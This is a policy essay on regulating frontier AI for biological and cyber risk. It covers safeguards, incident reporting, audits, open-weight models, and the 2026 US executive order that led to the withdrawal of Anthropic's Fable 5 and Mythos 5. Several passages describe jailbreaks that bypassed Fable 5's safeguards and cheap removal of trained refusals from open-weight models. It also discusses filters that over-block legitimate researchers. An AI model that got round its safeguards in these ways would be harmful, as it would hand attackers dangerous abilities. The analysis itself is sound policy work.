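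Safeguards and DNA screening also depend on each other. With its safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70% on SecureBio's test of getting past screening. If models freely helped users do this, suppliers' screening would stop fewer attackers.

In cybersecurity, a developer often can't tell an attacker's request from a defender's, so refusals are less reliable and monitoring matters more. Claude's safeguards didn't stop the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, but the company could detect and disrupt it because the attackers were using its service. Safeguards also vary widely in quality between developers. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation.

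Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and 100 of them intend harm. A filter that stops 95% of the dangerous users and 1% of everyone else would block 95 dangerous people and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of those blocked would be innocent. If an identity check then cleared nine in ten of the innocent users, about 1,000 researchers would still be blocked.

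Identity checks can also clear the wrong people. The cases of possible weapons work that Anthropic reported in September 2026 all involved scientists, and at least some such scientists could probably prove they belonged to a real institution. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring sensitive work after approving an account. SecureBio adds that a developer may switch off its filters for trusted users, which makes the refusals trained into the model more important.

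For biology, a duty to maintain effective safeguards is justified even if it inconveniences many researchers, because an outbreak can't be undone. The law should require developers to measure how often their safeguards block harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Otherwise developers could satisfy the duty by refusing nearly everything.

The case for restrictions is narrower in cybersecurity, because a safeguard that delays a hospital's technician may leave a flaw unpatched for longer. Developers should restrict the most dangerous abilities, such as writing exploits without human help, while giving verified defenders quick access. Monitoring would probably be enough for routine security questions.

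### Reporting incidents

California requires frontier AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the theft of a model's weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Criminals could therefore steal a company's most dangerous model, and the company would have no duty under this rule to tell the state until somebody was hurt, when a warning would come too late to prevent the harm.

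The definition also excludes useful information. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked caused no known harm, so their cases seem to fall outside the definition. Most cyberattacks would too, because few come close to killing 50 people or doing $1 billion in damage.

A better rule would cover near misses in biology and smaller cyberattacks. It would include theft of model weights, serious attempts at misuse and unauthorised break-ins by a developer's own models, whether or not anyone was hurt.

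Reporting incidents would add little work, since companies already investigate them for their own reasons. Different deadlines add some work, which one shared form and deadline would reduce. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with those in California and the EU's Code of Practice, which vary with the severity of the incident.

California keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymized summaries each year. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of a failed safeguard could help future attackers. But yearly summaries may be too slow and too general for other developers to learn from, so the state should also be able to warn them privately. Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reports to show which problems existing regulators can handle, which could make some new AI laws unnecessary.

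### Outside audits

Audits make the other duties more reliable by checking whether a company ran its tests, secured its weights and reported its incidents, but they don't directly reduce either risk. Özcan and colleagues point out that without openness and common standards, outsiders can't verify whether a company follows its framework or whether the framework works.

SecureBio's work shows that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed. But SecureBio tested a model, while the audits Illinois will require from 2028 will examine a company's compliance. Nobody can yet know how well those audits will work.

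Insurers might do part of this job, since an insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company it covers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, which weakens one argument for regulating them. It still predicts that companies will spend too little on safety research, because the costs come early and competitors share the benefits. It also describes developers as unlikely to be liable for some harms because the cause can be so hard to prove, so insurers would have little reason to inspect for those harms.

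A lighter alternative is the "safe harbor" that Bommasani and colleagues recommend, which would let outsiders test a model in good faith without fear of legal action. This would cost almost nothing and could uncover faults in safeguards, but outsiders still couldn't see how a company guards its weights or what it does with unreleased models. Yearly audits are worth trying for the few largest developers, with a review of the findings before other states adopt the same requirement.

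| Duty | Biology | Cyber | Main cost | Would a lighter duty do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on training and tests | Justified, because officials can speed up other defences | Justified, because defenders get notice | Staff time | No, this is already light |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Justified, though written tests are a poor guide to laboratory success | Justified, with strict containment | Weeks of work before release; laboratory trials take longer | No, disclosure alone favours companies that don't test |
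| Protecting the weights | Justified, above all for models well ahead of open ones | Justified, above all before release | Possibly high; slower research | Yes, for models that open ones already match |
| Safeguards and identity checks | Justified, even with some burden on researchers | Justified for the most dangerous abilities | Blocked legitimate work | In cyber, monitoring may be enough for routine requests |
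| Incident reports | Justified if they cover near misses | Justified if they cover smaller attacks | Low | No |
| Outside audits | Worth trying | Worth trying | Unknown; few qualified auditors | Perhaps, if independent testers have legal protection |

### Open-weight models are the hardest case

Several of these duties depend on the developer still controlling its model, but publishing the weights ends most of that control. Removing the trained refusals from one version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200, according to research cited by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of versions without its refusals appeared, despite the company's careful testing.

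Open-weight models also have substantial benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to an AI company. Researchers can examine how the model works, and security companies can adapt it to detect attacks. Nobody can suddenly change the model or raise its price. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety research.

NTIA weighed these benefits and risks for President Biden in 2024. It concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence on what the models can do, compare it with thresholds of concern, and then act if necessary. That was reasonable at the time, because NTIA thought no model then available helped more with biological and similar weapons than the internet did, and it was unsure how much open models added to cyber risk.

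The evidence has changed since then, especially on cybersecurity. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. The two models did about equally well on three simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42.

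Estimates of the overall lag depend on the method. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because another 29 days had passed. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Open-weight developers may be training more heavily for the public tests, so the shorter estimates could overstate their models' abilities.

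Reporting and testing can apply to open-weight models almost as easily as to closed ones, as long as both happen before release. Testers should also remove the model's refusals and test that version, since attackers will make one too. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with security-related data for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Maier, 2026). The filtered model still solved 81.0% of tasks on the company's own test of writing exploits, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering, probably because much of the skill comes from general training in coding. Filtering may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised, as AISI's results with protein models suggest.

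Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the US government's voluntary review of new models leaves out open-weight models made by American companies. Testing before release matters most for these models, because nobody can correct a mistake once the weights are public.

### Is a delay worth its cost?

If an open-weight model will have the same ability within months, restricting a closed model only delays attackers, but the delay can still be valuable. Suppose a new hacking ability would let attackers do $200 million of damage in the first month, and defenders' fixes reduce this by $20 million every month. If attackers get the ability immediately, they do $1.1 billion of damage over ten months. If they get it six months later, they do only $200 million, because most of the fixes are already in place. The restriction would then be worthwhile if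 it cost legitimate users less than $900 million.

Suppose a model's biological abilities add $200 million of expected harm every month, and nobody improves the defences. A six-month delay prevents $1.2 billion of expected harm, but the danger afterwards is as great as it would have been without the delay. The delay is still worthwhile if it costs less than $200 million a month, but to reduce the later danger, governments would need to use the time to improve defences, for instance by making DNA screening compulsory.

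These figures are invented, but there is real evidence that a few months matter in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. In the spring, before an open-weight model could do this, software makers still had time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. Organisations that did not act by then gained nothing from the delay.

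### What do foreign developers change?

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. American law can't stop the Chinese developer Moonshot from publishing a model, and a European ban on selling it wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) thinks in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

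A ban on American open-weight models alone would therefore achieve little at present. On 3 December the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure, while the Chinese model Kimi was 93 days behind. An attacker who couldn't download Ergo could download Kimi, a better model. The ban would mainly hurt American researchers and businesses that prefer not to use Chinese models.

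Foreign competition weakens the case for long restrictions on closed models too. If an American company withholds an ability for a year and a Chinese company publishes an equivalent after six months, the second half of the restriction is as burdensome as the first but protects hardly anyone. Foreign competition does less to weaken the case for reporting and testing. New abilities still tend to appear first in American closed models, so testing those models gives everyone some warning of what will soon be available for download.

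Governments can also test foreign models without the developer's cooperation. In July 2026, about a week before Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, British and American officials released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Such tests let officials tell defenders what to expect, although they can't delay a foreign release.

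American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models by training on their answers. If Chinese progress depends on this, protecting weights isn't enough, because a rival needs only an account. The columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disputes the accusation. Moonshot attributes the earlier Kimi K3 mainly to its own technical innovations, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies strengthened their defences against copying. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers don't depend entirely on distillation, though they could still be using answers collected earlier. Checking the accounts of very heavy users might slow such copying but is unlikely to stop Chinese progress.

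Some foreign developers also take precautions voluntarily. Moonshot says it doesn't want its open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier notes that outsiders can't check this comparison, which relies on an internal test. Still, other governments could ask Chinese developers to adopt Moonshot's principle formally, which would preserve at least some time for defenders.

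### Are the duties too weak?

Developers have no common standard for releasing model weights, so one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one with hardly any evaluation. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions, and developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. For the most sensitive models, verified users might get access to the weights for approved purposes. They also warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety.

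The least careful developer can undo everyone else's caution, so a common set of tests would help, and it would be a modest addition to existing laws. Requiring evidence of safety is more difficult because the available biology tests can show that a model is knowledgeable, but not that it is harmless. A strict rule could therefore block every capable open-weight model indefinitely. If only some countries adopted the rule, users could download an equivalent model from another country. A better first step would be to require the tests, publish a summary, and reserve stronger action for models with clearly alarming results.

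Uren makes the more fundamental objection that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious people, and he thinks the Five Eyes agencies' warning reflects the same belief. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions, but it makes reporting and testing more useful, because defenders need to know what attacks to expect.

### Are they excessive?

The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, has warned that rules based on the cost of computing could cover harmless systems and overlook smaller models with real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Both concerns are fair. But submitting a report and passing some tests is a small burden for the developer of a harmless model, so the first concern is a reason to keep the initial duties light. The second is a reason to extend regulation to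 dangerous small models.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, makes a stronger case against restrictions. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level of hacking ability, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. At the end of that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and accepted that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs.

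Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of sudden collapse, because defenders have evidently been able to respond, though under strain. But a few months' notice can reduce harms such as expensive repairs, so the argument weakens the case for banning open-weight models much more than it weakens the case for testing them.

Lambert is also right to treat the fears as a testable prediction. If losses from cyberattacks remain modest through 2027 while models like Kimi K3.1 Pro are freely available, regulators should relax some of the limits on hacking requests. A year without a biological attack would be much weaker evidence of low risk, because such attacks are rare anyway.

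## Do these risks justify government control over a model's release?

Control over release means that officials can stop a developer from offering a model or decide who may use it. This is a much heavier burden than reporting or testing, because everyone who would have used the model has to go without it. No US law sets up such a system for AI, but in June 2026 the Trump administration made one company withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a launch, both times because of hacking.

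### What the June order set up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a review of new models. The text in the Federal Register has three main elements:

1. **A classified benchmark.** Agencies develop secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying, consults other officials and then decides which models are "covered frontier models".
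2. **Early access.** A developer may ask whether a model is covered, and may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
3. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who gets the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no date for anyone else. A model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. Press reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release.

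Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only section 3, so it doesn't affect agencies' powers under other laws. Just Security adds that the president couldn't lawfully have created compulsory licensing this way, because the order doesn't rely on any statute that would allow it.

The review covers only cyber risk. Biology came first in the 2023 order's list of dangers but doesn't appear in the 2026 order. A model with extra training in biology, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5, could escape review if it wasn't good enough at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

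### Anthropic's withdrawn models

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

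Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

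Anthropic objected that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the same demonstration.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter reported by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. A dispute over one jailbreak thus left the company with continuing duties that Congress had never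 debated.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the unpublished framework

Before GPT-5.6 came out, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first request of its kind. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

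Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said the process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

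A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was ready, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) asked which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

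### The reported request on cryptography

In December the dispute spread from releasing models to doing research with them. On the 5th, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement disclosing that, while testing unreleased models, its researchers and OpenAI's had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

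*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The companies hadn't broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials also feared that China might steal the research. The NSA has disputed the reports of a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

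VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, government control over releases extends well beyond the two public cases. VandeHei didn't name the models, so outsiders can't judge whether those decisions were sound.

### Did officials identify a specific risk?

The directive against Anthropic was poorly suited to its apparent purpose. Anyone can use a jailbreak, but the directive applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a foreign Anthropic engineer trying to repair the model's safeguards could not. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might have unlocked.

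Officials could have explained the danger better. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a sufficiently broad jailbreak might give criminals a hacking tool that Anthropic had reserved for defenders. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find such a "universal" jailbreak. That would have been a specific and serious threat, but the Amazon report was weak evidence for it because the reported technique unlocked one narrow behaviour. Testers had also spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

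Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thinks that if Mythos is so dangerous, Fable 5 potentially is too. Albergotti also partly blames Anthropic for any overreaction, since it had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI dangers seriously. That explains why officials were alarmed, but an agency still needs to check a particular finding before acting on it for more than a few days.

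The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. Officials wanted time to test the model's security, which is a reasonable aim for a new model with stronger hacking abilities. But the limited preview also covered two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 and half the price, and people could already use GPT-5.5. Holding back Terra can't have kept much new ability from attackers, though releasing it might have let them make more attempts for the same money.

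### Could anyone challenge the evidence?

Most of what outsiders know about the Fable 5 case comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. The company says officials gave it only verbal evidence at first. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published an account that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

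Officials have also made later decisions harder to check. Days after the June order, they reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. CAISI still published an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with British colleagues in July. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it. Outsiders don't have the information to notice if the benchmark is faulty.

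A company can't prepare for a standard that doesn't exist. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June that the administration didn't seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release. The Center for American Progress disagrees with the foundation on much of technology policy, but both call the result a de facto licensing system. That description seems fair because, although OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, the government had forced its main rival's best models offline two weeks earlier.

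Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February over the use of its models, and Albergotti suggested the directive might have been political retribution. Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received only a request, though an innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard about the jailbreak and GPT-5.6 was not. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly give early access to political allies, or approve one company's model while blocking a competitor's.

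Smaller companies are at a disadvantage in seeking "trusted partner" status, which the order doesn't define. Just Security notes that one law firm was soon advising clients to approach agencies "proactively" for that status, and large companies already have the lawyers and contacts to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from smaller developers that August.

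### The case for speed and secrecy

A government sometimes has to act before it can prove its case. A hosted model is available to anyone with an account, and a jailbreak can spread in hours. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes alliance warned that leaders had months rather than years to prepare (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). If a government had to wait for a court hearing before restricting a model, the restriction could easily come too late.

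Some secrecy is also necessary. If an agency published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Officials may know which foreign groups are trying to misuse a model, and revealing that could expose their sources. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis, and that its approach so far seems smart.

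Cryptography is the best example, because a company can often fix a software flaw in days, but replacing an encryption method takes much longer. Even after speeding up their plans, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer methods in the first half of 2027. Publishing the details now would give attackers months to use them.

The need to keep software flaws secret doesn't justify keeping the rules secret too. The government could publish who is eligible to be a trusted partner, how long a restriction may last and how a company can contest it, without revealing any flaws. Even the public warnings about encryption were hard to interpret. One notice on 2 December found no immediate and widespread threat, while another that day, signed by the NSA alone, described a significant one. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic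 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

### Were the measures proportionate?

Whether a suspension is worth its cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing Fable 5 costs its users $100 million a day and that a broad jailbreak would let criminals do $10 billion of damage. A two-day suspension costs $200 million, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that damage by at least two percentage points. Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days, which would cost $1.8 billion and require a reduction of 18 points.

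Officials might reasonably have believed the first figure on the evening they sent the letter. They would need much better evidence to believe the second, and the tests Anthropic reported over the following two weeks counted against it.

Several narrower measures were available:

- The Commerce Department could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique. Anthropic later did this with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests.
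- Anthropic could have sent all security-related requests to a weaker model for a few days and left the rest of Fable 5 running.
- Officials could have left Mythos 5 with the partners who were using it for defence.
- A suspension could have expired after a few days unless officials produced evidence to extend it.

OpenAI chose something like the second option in September, when it limited only GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). People could use the model for ordinary tasks, such as spreadsheets, without waiting for a decision about cyberattacks.

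The directive also set defenders back by cutting off Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and for longer for some foreign partners. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so two weeks is roughly 7% to 12% of the head start that early access is meant to give defenders. The real loss was probably smaller, because the directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models.

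The reported pause on cryptography research is harder to assess. In their joint statement, the companies endorsed an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They added that early discovery gives defenders time to act. But if China could steal the results, American research might help it make those discoveries sooner. Better security and tight limits on who sees the findings would address theft without ending the research, so they should come first. A pause would make sense only if the companies couldn't keep the work secure.

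### Would a statute do better?

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could grant this power by letting officials block a model when they have evidence that it is unsafe, or by requiring every covered model to get approval before release.

| | Practice in 2026 | Power to block | Approval before release |
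|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Unclear | Developer may release unless officials object | Developer must wait for a decision |
| Criteria | Unpublished | Public, with secret test questions | Public, with secret test questions |
| Time limit | 30 days for the voluntary review; none known for restrictions | Restriction ends unless officials justify renewing it | Deadline for each decision |
| Appeal | No published route | Court, which can hear secret evidence in private | Court, which can hear secret evidence in private |
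| Main weakness | Outsiders can't detect mistakes or favouritism | Too late once weights are public | Delays harmless models |

Suppose developers produce 20 covered models a year, one of which is too dangerous to release. A 30-day approval process would delay the 19 harmless models by 570 days in total. If officials instead blocked four models for 30 days each, three of them by mistake, the harmless models would lose only 90 days in total. The dangerous model might be on sale for a while before officials acted, but its developer could switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

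That last step is impossible once a developer has published the weights. Approval before release is therefore easiest to justify for an open-weight model that is much more capable than any model people can already download. Yet the administration's voluntary review reportedly leaves out American open-weight models. Foreign developers could also publish an equivalent model, which limits what any national approval system can achieve.

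Critics have suggested ways to make either system fairer. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. The Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and many already have secure facilities. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, but a second opinion seems worth the delay when the decision affects millions of users.

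In June two House members released a bipartisan draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress ended the Illinois audits without replacing them, officials would gain power over releases but have less information for deciding which ones to block.

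Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking it to support binding government standards, require independent evaluation before a company uses a model even internally, and keep strong state laws in place. A week earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules, including required evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). No such law had passed by early December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was then suggesting that the government be able to block training as well as releases, while the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

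Sacks has a point, since the largest companies can afford an approval process that might ruin a small competitor. But companies with good connections gain even more from private negotiations with officials. With published criteria, small developers would at least know what they had to do, and a high capability threshold would exempt most of them.

### Does biology support approval better than hacking does?

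The evidence on hacking is much stronger. Testers can watch a model break into a simulated network, and they can get a useful result within 30 days. But the benefit of holding a model back lasts only until open-weight models catch up, and defenders need the same abilities to fix their software. This makes a much better case for short restrictions on the most dangerous hacking functions than for withholding whole models.

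Delaying a model's release could be more valuable for biosecurity than for cybersecurity. Society can't protect itself against a new outbreak as quickly as a company can fix a software flaw, and few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens. But it is hard to show that a particular model makes an attack more likely, and the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners from using AI.

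Even a much more alarming result might not be enough to justify withholding a model. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected imply about 400 more expected deaths a year if models made beginners far more successful in the laboratory and each outbreak killed 100,000 people. Preventing those deaths would be worth $4 billion a year if society would spend $10 million to prevent each one. Losing a model like Fable 5 for a year would cost $36.5 billion, using the invented figure of $100 million a day. The benefit would equal that cost if the average outbreak killed about 910,000 people, which is possible. But the forecasts don't isolate the effect of AI, and cheaper safeguards might prevent much of the harm first.

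A system for approving models based on biological risk would also need a test that a model could pass or fail. A good laboratory trial takes far longer than 30 days, so officials would have to rely mainly on written tests. The leading models already outscore experts on some of these tests, so an agency that treated a high score as proof of danger might have to block every leading model.

Officials could test whether a hosted model's safeguards work more easily than they could judge how dangerous its abilities are. SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's trained refusals within four days, and OpenAI corrected it before release. A law could let the government delay a highly capable model until its developer had fixed a serious fault of this kind. For an open-weight model, officials would have to judge the abilities themselves, because users can remove the safeguards, and current biological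 tests are a poor basis for that decision.
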